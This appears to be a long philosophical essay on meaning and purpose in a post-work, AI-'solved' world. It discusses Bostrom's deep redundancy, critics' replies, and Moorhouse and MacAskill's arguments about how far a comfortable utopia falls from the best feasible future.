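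In the post-instrumental condition, human effort stops being useful even to the person making it. People in a world that is merely rich still have to keep themselves fit, educate themselves and bring up their children, but here machines can do all of this for them. Bostrom calls the loss of jobs "shallow redundancy" and this further loss of usefulness "deep redundancy".

Finally, bodies and minds become plastic, so people can alter their abilities, moods and desires directly instead of working on them for years.

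### Exercise, study and children

Deep redundancy and plastic minds threaten the hobbies that were supposed to replace work. A woman might run five miles before breakfast because her doctor recommends it. Bostrom imagines tiny robots that could condition her body while she slept, which would remove her medical reason to run. If she runs because it lifts her mood, a small change to her brain could do that too. She may say that running has taught her perseverance, but in a plastic world she could acquire that in an afternoon. Her only remaining reason would be to run for its own sake, and she may find that she never liked running much.

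Learning has the same problem. Bostrom supposes that machines could edit a brain to add knowledge and skills without any study. A beginner at the cello could become an expert overnight, and he would play no better if he practised scales for ten years instead.

Discovery would suffer in a different way. If machines had already found out everything worth knowing, a scientist in a solved world could still work things out independently, but could never be the first to do so. The philosopher Harvey Lederman writes in Life & Letters (2026) that he grew up feeling that one way for a life to go well was to make a discovery. Even as a child, he sensed that geographical discovery was over, and he saw the polar explorers Roald Amundsen and Robert Falcon Scott as the last of their kind. Scott's party hauled their own sledges for much of the way and reached the South Pole in January 1912, a month after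 Amundsen. It was a tremendous journey, but the sight of Amundsen's flag devastated Scott because he had wanted to be first.

Parenting is harder to automate than exercise or learning, because a child wants some things from a particular person. Bostrom told Greenberg that if machines became better company than people, we would lose one way of being useful to our children, relatives and friends. Greenberg mentioned a friend who still preferred talking over her problems with him to talking with a machine, but no longer felt that way about some of her other friends. A father might find that a machine explained fractions to his daughter more clearly and never lost its temper at bedtime. If he insisted on doing everything himself and did it worse, he would be putting his own wish for a role above her good. But she may want her father to read to her, even if a machine would read better.

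### The purpose problem

Bostrom compares the things people have to do, such as earning the rent and brushing their teeth, to an insect's exoskeleton. The shell holds the soft parts together and gives them a shape. Every human life so far has had a shell of this kind, and he wonders whether people without one would become "contented pleasure blobs". His worry about purpose runs as follows:

1. A person has a purpose only if her own effort would help to reach a worthwhile goal.
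2. In a solved world, machines could reach almost any worthwhile goal at least as well without her effort.
3. So people in a solved world would have almost no purposes.

Most of the argument's difficulty is in the exceptions that the word "almost" allows. Some goals require a particular person to reach them. A machine can put a golf ball into a hole, but if a woman wants to get round the course in eighty strokes, she has to do it herself. Bostrom has to find goals like this and show that some of them matter.

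If minds can be reshaped, a quicker solution is to change people until they feel that their lives are full of purpose. Scott Alexander suggests in his *Book Review* that engineers could give everybody a sense of meaning as strong as a mystic's. People would then not be bored, but the feeling might be wrong, as it seems to be when Taylor's Sisyphus is drugged into loving his stone. Alexander says this solution feels like cheating, and he reads Bostrom's book as a series of solutions for people with increasingly strict ideas of what counts as cheating.

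### Enjoyment and its objects

Pleasure is the first of Bostrom's five defences of life in a solved world. He thinks people dismiss it too easily because they picture a drug addict on a dirty mattress. They might change their minds, he says, if they could sample the pleasures that advanced technology would provide, and pleasure might turn out to be the most important single thing in such a world. Alexander imagines someone walking through the woods at sunrise with the joy of a new parent and the excitement of Einstein first glimpsing relativity, then walking somewhere else in the afternoon with a different mixture of feelings. A hedonist would find nothing of value missing from this life, and everyone else can at least agree that the worst outcome of a solved world would be rather pleasant. But pleasure alone does not give people anything to attend to or do.

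Bostrom next adds "experience texture", meaning that people's pleasure would have an object, such as beauty, truth or goodness. He notes that some traditional ideas of heaven are like this, with the blessed feeling love because they contemplate God. Technology could also improve people's ability to appreciate things. Alexander suggests giving everyone the refinement of the critic Harold Bloom, then art that far surpasses Shakespeare's. He says that scholars already spend their lives on great books and that nobody thinks those lives are meaningless.

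A life of contemplation is better than bare pleasure because the enjoyment fits its object. It also avoids the main fault of the experience machine, since the reader of a great poem is under no illusion about what she is doing. But scholars also edit texts, teach students and argue with one another, and they may discover something nobody knew. A life of contemplation includes the reading but few of these other activities.

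### Goals that people set themselves

The third defence is activity done for its own sake. Machines can't make dancing pointless for a couple who dance because they like it, since there is no further result for a machine to produce. The same is true of a walk along a beach or a long conversation. People in a solved world could therefore be active and not just receptive. But these activities usually lack a goal to work towards. A couple who only want to dance can't fail at it, and they have no particular reason to practise the difficult turn they keep getting wrong.

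Artificial purpose, like that of Suits's golfer, provides that reason. If the couple decide to master the difficult turn by practice alone, an overnight brain edit would not count, so they have something to strive for and a real chance of failing. Bostrom thinks a future in which people contemplate beauty, play games and greatly enjoy both already looks much better than one of pleasure alone.

Bostrom admits that some people will still regard such purposes as fake, because nobody needs the ball to be in the hole. The couple can also give up their goal at any time and lose nothing else, whereas a farmer who stops ploughing will go hungry. The couple could have themselves altered to want the turn desperately, but then they would be like Peer with his table legs.

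### The pledge to be sad

Bostrom turns to what people want from one another to find purposes they have not simply invented for themselves. Suppose a woman cares whether her friend gets what he wants, and he wants her to do a certain thing herself. She can't send a machine to do it, because then he would not get what he wanted.

Alexander describes a starker version, in which A pledges to be sad unless B climbs Everest. If she can't make herself sad by willpower, she has her brain adjusted so that she is. B now has to climb the mountain to save A from misery, and nobody can do it for him. A agrees because giving B a purpose lets her make a difference too. Alexander finds the scheme a little gimmicky, and Bostrom called his own version "a bit hokey".

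Once A has made the pledge, B's purpose seems real enough. A would really be sad if B didn't make the climb, and taking a helicopter instead wouldn't prevent that. B's purpose therefore meets the definition of purpose that created the problem.

The weakness is in A's reason for pledging. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the sadness would cost A 10 units of wellbeing and that B has a 90 per cent chance of reaching the top. Her expected loss is

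0.1 × 10 = 1.

If B succeeds, A ends up as well off as if she had never pledged, apart from what she gains by helping him. B could have had the exercise and the view without her. The pledge is therefore worth making only if B's having a purpose and A's part in supplying it are together worth more than 1. Someone who thinks purpose has no final value should see the pledge as a pointless risk. The case can show that purposes are possible in a solved world, but not that they are worth having, because the pledge makes sense only if they are.

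B also has an easier way to help, since the technology that will make A sad could cure her. If she refuses treatment, he is climbing to relieve a misery she has chosen to keep. Many people in his position would be annoyed with her.

A mother might want her son to sing at her eightieth birthday and have no interest in a machine that could imitate his voice perfectly. Her wish gives him the same sort of reason that the pledge gives B. But if B cares only about A's happiness, he should be glad to press a button that dissolved her pledge before he set out. The son would lose something if a button made his mother indifferent to his singing, because the wish is part of her affection for him. I think a purpose that comes from another person is more valuable when that person wants the thing for its own sake than when they adopted the wish to keep somebody busy.

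Sport can supply purposes of this better kind, as Alexander notes. Millions of people really care whether their team wins the World Cup, and they didn't start caring in order to give the players something to do.

### Songs, fasts and wedding speeches

The birthday song is an example of Bostrom's last defence, which rests on social and cultural ties. Greenberg's example was a wedding speech. A machine might write a very good one, but the couple could fairly be disappointed that their friend had put no thought into it, because they wanted to know what he had to say about them.

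Traditions similarly depend on people taking part themselves. Bostrom says that if robots performed a community's rituals, the community would not have kept up its tradition. Alexander gives the example of fasting on Yom Kippur, which nobody can build a robot to do for them. An atheist might honour her ancestors instead. If her grandmother hoped that her descendants would remember her, only they can fulfil that hope.

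Bostrom thinks there are many reasons of this sort, which he calls quiet values. He says pain and injustice are so pressing that people hardly notice subtler reasons for acting, such as upholding a custom or giving their lives a beautiful shape, just as they can't see the stars by day because the sun is so bright. If the pressing problems were gone, people could notice these subtler reasons and would be right to give them more weight.

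Part of this is convincing. A woman who postpones tracing her family's history because her father is ill has a reason to trace it all along, and she may spend the winter acting on it after he recovers. But she can act on that reason without it having become any stronger. If relieving her father's pain mattered a hundred times as much, his recovery would leave her with a much weaker reason than the one she lost. Bostrom also needs the claim that quiet values are more important than they now seem. That may be true, but people with nothing urgent to do would have a motive to believe it even if it were false.

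Alexander doubts that religion would survive in a solved world. Far more intelligent people might work out which religion, if any, was true. If the answer was atheism, worship would lose its point. If one religion turned out to be true in every detail, he thinks going to church would be like paying taxes. He also asks how people could pray when they had no unmet needs, or atone for sins they could have engineers remove from their characters.

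These objections seem strongest against prayers that ask for something. A family that keeps a fast because their great-grandparents kept it in harder times could continue after every question about the universe was settled, but they would need to still care about those great-grandparents. Bostrom's ties give people purposes only while the ties last, and in a plastic world anyone who found a tie burdensome could have it removed.

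### Places without rescue

The purposes that come from songs and fasts involve little danger, so someone who agrees with James that a significant life takes risk and endurance may want more. Bostrom briefly mentions zones where people have suspended utopia, and Alexander says these few sentences are the only ones in the book that he appreciated without reservation. A climber who falls into a crevasse there can't summon machines to carry her home, and if she dies, her death is permanent.

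Outside such a zone, a climber may try hard to reach a summit, but her survival never depends on how well she ties a knot. Inside it, staying alive becomes a goal that only her own effort can reach. She has still chosen the danger, as mountaineers do now. The zone also removes the easy way out that Yudkowsky thought would make a challenge feel less real.

Alexander points out that an injured climber at the bottom of a crevasse may shout that she regrets her choice and wants to be rescued. The zone's managers could give her a safe word that brings help, but then she has an easy way out after all. If they don't, they must let her die because of a decision she made when she was safe and comfortable, even though they could save her immediately. Alexander asks whether such zones should even be legal.

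Present-day expeditions rarely raise this question so sharply, since rescuers who don't reach a climber in a storm normally can't. In a solved world, the lack of rescue would always be somebody's decision. The climber might also be giving up centuries of life and leaving behind people who never agreed to the arrangement. Most countries that allow dangerous sports still expect rescuers to try, and it is hard to see why the climber's wish for a more serious climb should release them from doing so. A zone with a safe word seems the most that a decent society could offer, even though it would disappoint the people who most wanted the zone.

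Arguing over the rules might itself be valuable. Alexander observes that many philosophers have regarded politics as the highest human activity, that Bostrom barely discusses it, and that people in a solved world would still have to settle questions like this one. They could let machines draft the law, but they might reasonably want to decide for themselves what they owe a woman in a crevasse.

Alexander also imagines farming villages where people go hungry if the corn fails, and a simulation in which someone lives for a century as Napoleon with little or no memory of being anyone else. The simulation has the same problems as the experience machine, and another that concerns the other people in it. If the soldiers who follow Napoleon to Russia are real people, they die to give him a sense of purpose, which is hard to justify. If they aren't real, he hasn't led anyone. Alexander notices the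 first part of this problem himself when he says that eighteenth-century France was full of starving peasants and smallpox victims as well as one Napoleon.

### Meaning and what might replace it

Bostrom's defences give people plenty to enjoy and a fair amount to do, but hardly any way to make the world much better. The philosopher Thaddeus Metz's test for a meaningful life requires people to be oriented towards the good in a way that produces value. Nobody can meet that test if human effort is wholly redundant, and according to Hammerton, Bostrom accepts that life in a solved world would fail it.

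Bostrom replies that people can also orient themselves towards the good by loving and appreciating it, and that a solved world would contain a great deal of good to love. Under his own theory, "meaning as encompassing transcendental purpose", a life can have meaning without producing anything good. Wolf similarly counted honouring a valuable thing as a way of engaging with it. Bostrom also argues that the beauty and pleasure of people's lives might make up for some loss of meaning.

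Hammerton finds both replies incomplete. Bostrom presents a plausible theory of meaning but doesn't systematically defend it against its rivals. He also gives no account of how to weigh different goods against each other, so he can't tell us whether beauty and pleasure would make up for lost meaning.

The second criticism may be too demanding. People compare meaning with comfort whenever they choose between a worthwhile job and an easy one, and they don't need a general account of value to do it. Hardly anyone would turn down Yudkowsky's thirty-dollar cure for cancer to keep a researcher's work meaningful. Such comparisons strongly support a solved world, and Bostrom himself says that getting rid of all the bad things might be reason enough to want one. But his book is meant to explain what else would be good about it. Hammerton's complaint is fair there, because such examples don't help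 us compare a world with a little useful work left in it to a world with none when both are free of disease.

An example makes the criticism of Metz's test easier to assess. Two sisters love the same wood. One replants it after a fire, and the other only walks there every day and knows each tree. The first sister's life seems to have gained something that the second's has not, but the second sister's love of the wood seems to add some meaning too. If so, people in a solved world would have less meaning available from work like replanting, but Bostrom can fairly say that love like the second sister's would remain a source of it.

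Bostrom's list of goods is narrower than he might wish. Contemplation, games, friendship and tasteful customs are what a scholar in a rich and peaceful country would be likely to choose. People in many earlier societies cared more about honour, victory over their enemies or having many descendants, and they would find little of this in his book. Values have changed so much in a few centuries that the inhabitants of a solved world would probably have different ones. Bostrom partly recognises this. When he discussed artificial companions with Greenberg, he said it is hard to form an opinion that reflects more than one's own upbringing and personality.

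Alexander also complains that Bostrom includes several short stories in the book but sets none in a solved world. After finishing the book, Alexander was not sure he could write such a story about people whose lives would look happy and meaningful from outside. He considers this a fair test of a solved world, but Karnofsky's work on utopias gives some reason to doubt that, since almost any good society sounds unappealing on paper. It is more telling that Alexander could name sports, communities and ritual as ingredients but could not see how they would interact in a world without limits.

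### Children, the retired and the wish to be useful

In a 2026 interview on the New York Times podcast *Interesting Times*, Bostrom again offered children and retired people as models for life without work. Young children don't work for a living, he said, but seem to have a good life playing with friends and inventing things. He added that retired people with enough money and perfect health often have great lives travelling, seeing their grandchildren and playing golf. He acknowledged that living this way would require some cultural change.

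The obvious objection is that children and retired people are part of a larger system of give and take. Children can play because adults grow the food and run the hospitals, and the adults expect them to do their share one day. Retired people have already done theirs. Someone who took from others all her life and gave nothing back would be a freeloader, and most groups, from hunting bands to student houses, treat freeloaders harshly.

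That complaint is about fairness, and it depends on somebody else having to do the work. A student who never washes up leaves the dishes to his housemates. In a solved world there are no housemates at the sink, because machines wash everything, so nobody can be exploited by another person's idleness. (If the machines were conscious and disliked the work, the complaint would return, and Bostrom does count the treatment of digital minds among the problems that people must solve first.)

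The idea that contributing is good for the person who contributes still stands. Bostrom grants that many people take pride in being the breadwinner, or in making some difference to their family or society. A retired nurse may enjoy her garden partly because she spent forty years looking after people, so her contentment is poor evidence that someone who goes straight from childhood to gardening would be content too. Young children are a better example for Bostrom, since they have contributed nothing and don't mind. But a six-year-old also expects to grow up, and much of her play is pretending to be a doctor or a bus driver.

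People who are useful are usually wanted too, but a person can be wanted without being useful. A grandfather who can no longer mend the children's bicycles is less useful to them, but they may want his company as much as before. The social ties Bostrom describes protect people who are wanted from losing their purpose, but they do little for a man who needs to feel that things would go wrong without him. It isn't clear that a good society should try to meet that need, because that would mean leaving things able to go wrong.

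A more serious danger is that people might stop wanting one another's company. Bostrom told Greenberg that artificial companions could become better friends than most human beings, just as some people are already more charming and less tiresome than others. He wondered whether the common view that it is better to spend time with real people was a generational prejudice that those who grew up with such companions would not share. Greenberg answered that it mattered to him whether his companions were conscious, and that talking to machines without experiences would lose much of its meaning. Bostrom suspected that people would stop thinking about the question after a while, and added that some of the machines might be conscious anyway.

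This possibility weakens his defence more than the charge of freeloading does. The son has a reason to sing at the birthday party only because his mother wants him and not a better singer. If she came to prefer a perfectly attentive artificial son, he would lose that reason, even if she was happier, and neither pleasure nor golf would restore it. The social ties that are supposed to survive every advance in technology depend on people continuing to care who sings, and on *Clearer Thinking* Bostrom declined to predict whether they will.

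### Chapman on life without hope

David Chapman, who writes about how people find and lose meaning, thinks most of this anxiety is misplaced. In *Meaning after an AI eucatastrophe*, Chapman (2026) uses "eucatastrophe" to mean a sudden turn of events that averts an impending doom. He says he has no idea whether advanced machines will bring one about. If they do, he expects people to find some things less meaningful and others more so, as they always have. Love affairs and public quarrels that once seemed immensely important fade, and new concerns replace them.

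He is not worried about losing work either. He thinks work is meaningful only for a minority, while many other people like the company but find the tasks tedious. A greatly improved form of village life could give them the company without the tasks.

Chapman uses "meaning" broadly. In *What is “Meaningness”*, a dialogue about Chapman's ideas, Worley takes him to mean purpose, including importance and why things matter to people. Many things could still matter to people in a solved world. But Chapman's argument from past experience is weaker than it looks. New concerns have always replaced old ones among people who still had to earn a living and look after each other, and that doesn't guarantee that anything would replace having things that need doing.

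Chapman's more distinctive claim is that hope for the future might end, and that this may be for the best. The journalist Kelsey Piper, whom Hanania quotes with some irritation in *Humans Were Never in Control*, fears a world whose output rises a hundredfold or even a thousandfold but which offers most people little to look forward to. Chapman sees hope as a way of avoiding the present by living in an imagined future, and thinks it never worked. If people could no longer do that, they might notice what is meaningful where they are. Some Eastern traditions also discourage attachment to purpose. Bostrom mentions this only in passing, although it would dissolve his problem more completely than any of his five defences.

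Keynes would have sympathised, since he hoped that people who care only about the future would give way to people who could enjoy the present. But people can look forward to something without neglecting the present. A man building a boat with his daughter enjoys this afternoon's planing and sanding partly because they plan to sail it in June. If he didn't care about June, he would still have the smell of the wood and her company, but he would no longer be working towards a boat they could sail together.

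## How a free and happy world could still fall far short

The father building a boat with his daughter enjoys his afternoons and has something to look forward to. Moorhouse and MacAskill, of the research organisation Forethought, doubt that a world where everybody lived as well as he does would be about as good as it could be. They describe a future called the common-sense utopia, in which a hundred billion people are alive at any time, all of them wonderfully happy. People can choose among many cultures and do almost anything that doesn't harm others. Science keeps advancing safely, bargaining has replaced war, and Earth is a natural paradise. Animals and any artificial minds hardly suffer.

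Most people would gladly settle for the common-sense utopia. Some hold a view that Moorhouse and MacAskill call easygoing liberalism, which says that it hardly matters what people choose once they are rich and free. On this view, the common-sense utopia must have most of the value that any future could have. Moorhouse and MacAskill think it may have only a small part of that value, and that its inhabitants might never notice what was missing.

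### Measuring a future by a gamble

Moorhouse and MacAskill call a future near-best, or a eutopia, if it has at least 90 per cent of the value of the best feasible future, and mostly great if it has at least 50 per cent. The best feasible future, which need not be perfect, is one that a well-informed forecaster would give humanity only a one in ten thousand chance of beating.

To make sense of these percentages, they give extinction a value of 0 and the best feasible future a value of 1. They then measure any other future by comparing it with a gamble. Suppose a woman can have a certain future for sure, or a gamble that gives the best feasible future with probability *p* and extinction otherwise. The gamble is worth

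*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*.

If she thinks the two options are equally good when *p* is 0.3, the future she could have for sure is worth 0.3.

This definition makes claims about fractions of value much bolder than they sound. Anyone who says that the common-sense utopia has 1 per cent of the value of the best feasible future must also think it worse than a gamble with a 2 per cent chance of that future and a 98 per cent chance of extinction. Someone might call the best future ten times as good as the common-sense utopia and still prefer the utopia to an even chance of the best future or extinction. Those views are inconsistent, because the preference implies that the utopia is worth at least half as much as the best future.

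The measure also requires people to be able to rank any two futures, however different. Someone who thinks a world of monks and a world of explorers are not comparable can't use it, and Moorhouse and MacAskill set such views aside without calling them unreasonable. But the measure doesn't require anyone to take the gamble. A person can think the riskier prospect is more valuable and still believe it would be wrong to stake other people's lives on it.

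The fractions affect what people should work on. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) supposes that humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving this century and that the future will be worth 0.1 if it does. Removing all risk of extinction would then add 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 to the expected value of the future. Turning every future in which humanity survives into the best feasible one would add 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, 36 times as much. He says these figures are close to his own views, though he is less sure that anyone can do much to improve the distant future.

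### Flaws without victims

Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that most people since the invention of farming have lived in societies with grave moral flaws, such as slavery or the subjection of women. These wrongs were often not obvious at the time, even to their victims. They think society today is also gravely flawed, chiefly because tens of billions of animals live in misery on farms each year. A future society could also make a serious moral mistake that hardly anyone in it recognises.

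Some of the mistakes Moorhouse and MacAskill list concern population. If the value of a world is its total wellbeing, a small population of very happy people would miss almost all the value that a vast population could have had, even if people in the vast one were less happy. On other theories the small population would be better. Digital minds present a similar problem. People might own them and treat them much worse than they should, or might give them votes and soon be outnumbered by minds that run society by values nobody now shares. Moorhouse and MacAskill don't say which answers are right, but they argue that often no choice is safe on every reasonable view.

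Even so, the common-sense utopia already excludes the worst things on the historical list. Nobody is a slave, and animals hardly suffer. Most of what might still be wrong with it is that good things are missing, such as the billions more people who could have lived around other stars. Those people do not exist, so they have no complaint, and nobody who does exist is worse off without them. Someone who thinks morality is mainly about how people treat one another will not see what is missing as a catastrophe comparable to slavery.

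Moorhouse and MacAskill also offer a psychological reason why the best futures look closer than they are. People often believe that one more thing, such as a better job, would make their lives nearly ideal. Once they get it, they notice what else they lack. Citizens of a world that seems nearly perfect to us might do the same. At most, this shows that people underestimate the distance to the best future, not how large that distance is.

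### Multiplying instead of adding

To explain how one flaw could ruin an otherwise excellent future, Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the value of a future may be the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity. If each factor has a score between 0 and 1, the product can be very low even when the average is high:

| Scores | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Five factors at 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.33 |
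| Ten factors at 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.11 |
| Four factors at 1 and one at 0.05 | 0.81 | 0.05 |

A future with five equal factors would need to score 0.87 on each to be mostly great and nearly 0.98 to be near-best.

Moorhouse and MacAskill also consider the case where each score is a random number between 0 and 1. With five scores multiplied together, a future that is better than three-quarters of the others is worth 0.034, while one that is better than 99.9 per cent of them is worth 0.48. The first has only about 7 per cent of the value of the second. If we averaged the scores instead, the first would have about two-thirds of the value of the second.

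The conclusion therefore depends on which goods multiply the value of others. One way to tell is to imagine a good gone and see whether the others lose their value too. Consciousness passes this test on most views, since a galaxy full of machines that felt nothing would gain little from being large and orderly. Freedom from severe depression comes close, because a severely depressed woman may get little from her friends, her health or her money (Moorhouse and MacAskill use a similar example). Music mostly adds to the value of a life rather than multiplying it, because a man who has never been able to hear music lacks one good thing, but his friendships are worth as much as anyone else's.

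A lack of variety or freedom would probably remove some of a world's value, but not all of it. Suppose a world without any variety would keep 60 per cent of its value. The factor for variety then runs from 0.6 to 1, and the worst possible mistake about it would remove 40 per cent of the total. If every factor had a minimum of 0.6, no single flaw could destroy most of the value, although five factors at their minimum would together leave only 8 per cent. One mistake can therefore ruin the future only if some factor can fall nearly to zero, which multiplying the factors doesn't guarantee.

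The product also depends on how finely we divide the factors. If we score freedom as a single factor at 0.8, it takes away a fifth of the value. If we split it into freedom of speech, movement and worship and score each at 0.8, the three together take away almost half. Hurka's measure of achievement had the same weakness. The factors are also probably not independent. A society wise enough to treat its animals well will probably treat its digital minds better than average too.

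Scores between 0 and 1 also can't represent futures worse than extinction, such as one that spread suffering through the galaxy. Allowing negative scores would not help, because two negative numbers multiply to a positive one, so a world that was cruel in two ways would be scored as good. Moorhouse told readers in *Better Futures Discussion Thread* that he and MacAskill left out negative futures to focus on making good futures better, and that they didn't think negative futures were very unlikely or unimportant. That is a reasonable limit for an essay, but somebody deciding whether to make humanity more powerful would need to know how likely the terrible futures were, and the product model can't include them.

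### How value grows with size

Moorhouse and MacAskill's second argument starts from how much better a world becomes as it gets larger, and doesn't rely on multiplication.

An *unbounded* view sets no upper limit on value. The simplest version is linear, so twice as many equally happy people are twice as good. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that humanity could eventually affect twenty billion galaxies. On the linear view, an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would have one twenty-billionth of the value of the best feasible future, and the common-sense utopia, which stays near one star, would have far less. Size alone would not be enough, because some uses of a galaxy's resources are probably many times better than others. Moorhouse and MacAskill cite Bertrand Russell, who wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of love's ecstasy. They suspect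 he was exaggerating but think minds unlike ours might have far better experiences than any human has had.

A linear view also has the strange implication that a one in 100,000 chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than the certainty of the common-sense utopia. People who can't accept this may prefer a *bounded* view, on which each addition to the world matters less than the one before and total value never passes some limit. But if the limit applies to the whole universe, a bounded view gives almost the same results as a linear one, because anything humanity does is a tiny change to an enormous total. To avoid this, the limit has to apply to the difference humanity makes.

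Even then, a future's value depends heavily on how we combine the good and the bad. Suppose an amount *x* of good is worth *x*/(1 + *x*), where one unit is the good in a common-sense utopia. That utopia is worth 0.5, just enough to be mostly great. Now suppose people settle 10²² stars, and each has one unit of good except for one star, which has one unit of bad. If we use this formula to value the good and the bad separately and then subtract, the good is worth almost 1 and the bad takes away 0.5. The total is slightly under 0.5, so the bad at that one star is enough to keep the future from being mostly great.

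We could instead subtract the bad from the good before applying the formula, which would bring the total to almost 1. But then, if a million galaxies of misery exactly cancelled out some number of happy galaxies, adding one common-sense utopia around a single star would raise the total from 0 to 0.5, which seems far too much. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that most plausible views are "fussy", meaning that they count few futures as close to the best, and that the easygoing exceptions are hard to defend.

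Easygoing views do have odd consequences, but so do fussy ones. Someone could reject the separate method because it gives so much weight to a single bad star, and reject the linear view because it favours a tiny chance of something greater over the common-sense utopia. The choice depends on which oddities a person can accept, and the judgement that the utopia is better than the gamble is among the clearest that most people have in this area.

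People who can't decide between the views might take an average. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider someone who divides her confidence equally among three views, one that gives the common-sense utopia 0.0001 and two that give it 0.8. The average is about 0.53, so the utopia would still be mostly great. They object that this method makes an unbounded view count for less as the universe gets bigger. In the 1920s, astronomers began to discover that the reachable universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought. That would have cut the unbounded view's influence on ordinary choices to less than a billionth of what it had been, which seems absurd. They prefer methods that give the unbounded view more weight, but they admit that such comparisons are very difficult and don't draw a firm conclusion.

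### When the measure leaves something out

Besides aiming at too little, people could aim very hard at the wrong thing. An optimised outcome is one that somebody chooses because it scores highest on some measure of value, and that measure can be incomplete. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky argued that human values have many parts and that leaving out just one can make a future almost worthless.

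Yudkowsky's best-known example is a powerful planner that shares all our values except boredom, so it doesn't mind repetition. It would spend some of its resources looking for the best possible experience, then use the rest to repeat that experience for ever, because it would have no reason to produce anything else. His *In Praise of Boredom* lists boredom, sympathy and consciousness as the three human qualities whose loss would remove most of the future's expected value.

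Leaving something valuable out of a measure does more harm when the measure is strongly optimised. Suppose a society divides ten units of effort between happiness and variety, and the value of the result is the two amounts multiplied together. An even split gives 5 × 5 = 25. A careless society that puts seven units into happiness and three into variety still gets 7 × 3 = 21. A planner that measures only happiness puts all ten units into it and gets 10 × 0 = 0. The careless society does better because it doesn't pursue happiness hard enough to take all the effort away from variety.

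If the values of the two goods were added instead, every split would be worth 10 and the planner would do no harm. The example therefore supports Yudkowsky only if variety is the kind of good whose absence spoils the others. His claim is also about planners that push their measure to its limit. A town council that cares too little about variety might build some dull streets, but it could not make everybody's life the same and would not want to.

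Calling the repeated experience almost worthless is also too strong. By stipulation, it is the best experience possible, and whoever has it enjoys it completely. A hedonist would think the planner had succeeded. Others can think a great deal is missing and still consider this future much better than an empty universe.

### A world of identical lives

Yudkowsky's example could describe one person having the same experience for ever, in which case the problem is that her life lacks novelty. But the planner might instead create billions of separate people who each live the same excellent life once. None of them would experience any repetition, so if this world is worse than a varied one, it is not because anything is wrong with any individual life.

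*The Saturation View* (Forethought, 2026), which MacAskill wrote after working on the idea with the philosopher Christian Tarsney, compares two worlds. In Variety, a vast number of people live very good lives, and hardly any two lives are alike. In Homogeneity, the same number of people are exact copies of the best-off person in Variety. MacAskill thinks Variety is better, but says he knows of no formal theory of population that implies this. He explains why using two principles that are part of most such theories.

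With three people in place of a vast number, the reasoning goes like this:

1. In the varied world, three very different people have wellbeing of 8, 9 and 10.
2. Raise all three to 10 but leave them as different as before. This world is better, because some people have gained and nobody has lost.
3. Replace them with three identical people who also have 10 each. If only the number of people at each level of wellbeing matters, this world is exactly as good as the last.
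4. So the three identical people are better than the original three.

Someone who prefers the varied world has to reject the third step and hold that it matters who has the wellbeing as well as how much there is. MacAskill does so, and keeps versions of both principles that apply only when the kinds of life stay the same.

He gives several reasons for valuing variety. One is that most people offered an extraordinarily long life would rather have many different wonderful experiences than repeat the same one, even if they could never be bored. He suggests that we judge a world by imagining that we live every life in it, one after another, in which case we should want variety across lives too. The analogy between a world and one long life is weak, because nobody in Homogeneity lives more than one of its lives, and the sameness would trouble only an observer who remembered them all.

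MacAskill's comparison with art is better. Michelangelo's *David* seems to have a special value because it was the first of its kind, and each replica adds less. The same could be true of kinds of life. He imagines a moment more wonderful than anything people have known, which nobody ever experiences because copies of a slightly better one fill the world instead. He feels this would be a tremendous loss.

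An earlier essay, *Population ethics and the value of variety*, compares ten equally happy people who are exactly alike with ten equally happy people who are all different. The second group seems more valuable to the essay's author. This version has the flaw that Weijers and Nicholls found in Rowland's question about Boris, because readers can choose the varied group without giving up any happiness. MacAskill's version is a harder test because Homogeneity contains more wellbeing, so a reader who prefers Variety has to give some up.

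MacAskill turns the idea into a theory in which every kind of experience has a place on a map, and happy experiences light up their part of it. Each addition to a region brightens it less than the last. By the earlier formula, nine units of wellbeing in one region would be worth 9/10 = 0.9, while one unit in each of nine regions would be worth 9 × ½ = 4.5. But in reply to comments on *The Saturation View*, he said that a second identical blissful life would add almost as much as the first, and that returns would fall noticeably only when the number of similar lives was very large.

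A reader of the Forethought newsletter asked why brightness should have a fixed ceiling, when value could grow ever more slowly without stopping. A ceiling helps MacAskill avoid fanatical gambles, but that doesn't show that one exists. He also admits that the theory has hard-to-accept consequences for very bad worlds. If the badness of suffering has a ceiling too, torturing a billionth person in the same way makes the world hardly any worse, though the torture is as bad for her as it was for the first.

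*The Reified Referent* suggests that variety may be useful for exploration without being good in itself, and warns those who care most about suffering that valuing variety could lead people to create worse experiences as well as better ones. The theory would also leave the danger of optimising an incomplete measure. Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* treats MacAskill's map as something people could measure and score, and therefore optimise. Because the map normally records experiences, a planner could fill all of it using Nozick's experience machines, giving each user a different happy dream. Anyone who thinks real friends matter would find something missing from that future.

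### Hedging between two ideals

A simpler reason people may prefer a varied world is that they don't know which way of living is best. Suppose a planner thinks a life of contemplation and a life of exploration are equally likely to be ideal, and that whichever isn't ideal is worth nothing. She can devote the whole world to one or give half to each.

If she devotes the whole world to one ideal, she has an even chance of a value of 1 or 0, so the expected value is 0.50. If she splits the world equally, half of it is sure to go to the right ideal. The value of that half depends on how quickly value grows with size. If value grows with the square root of the share, half a world is worth √0.5, or about 0.71, so splitting is better. If value is linear, half a world is worth 0.50 and the two plans are equal. But if she thought contemplation even slightly more likely to be right, the best plan under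 linear value would be to give it the whole world.

If she measures value by gambles, as Moorhouse and MacAskill do, her attitude to risk is already part of the measure. Preferring a guaranteed half-world to an even chance of a whole one, even just because it is safer, means that she values the half-world at more than 0.50 and so thinks returns diminish.

This kind of hedging gives variety only instrumental value. If the planner learned for certain that contemplation was best, she would have no reason to keep any explorers. MacAskill accepts that hedging explains part of the preference for Variety but thinks the preference survives when he sets uncertainty aside. This is hard to confirm, because readers told that one life is best may still doubt it, just as readers told that the experience machine never breaks down may still worry that it will. Even if variety isn't good in itself, the hedging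 argument is enough to rule out a world of identical lives for people who don't know which life is best and who think that returns diminish.

### A small fraction of the best

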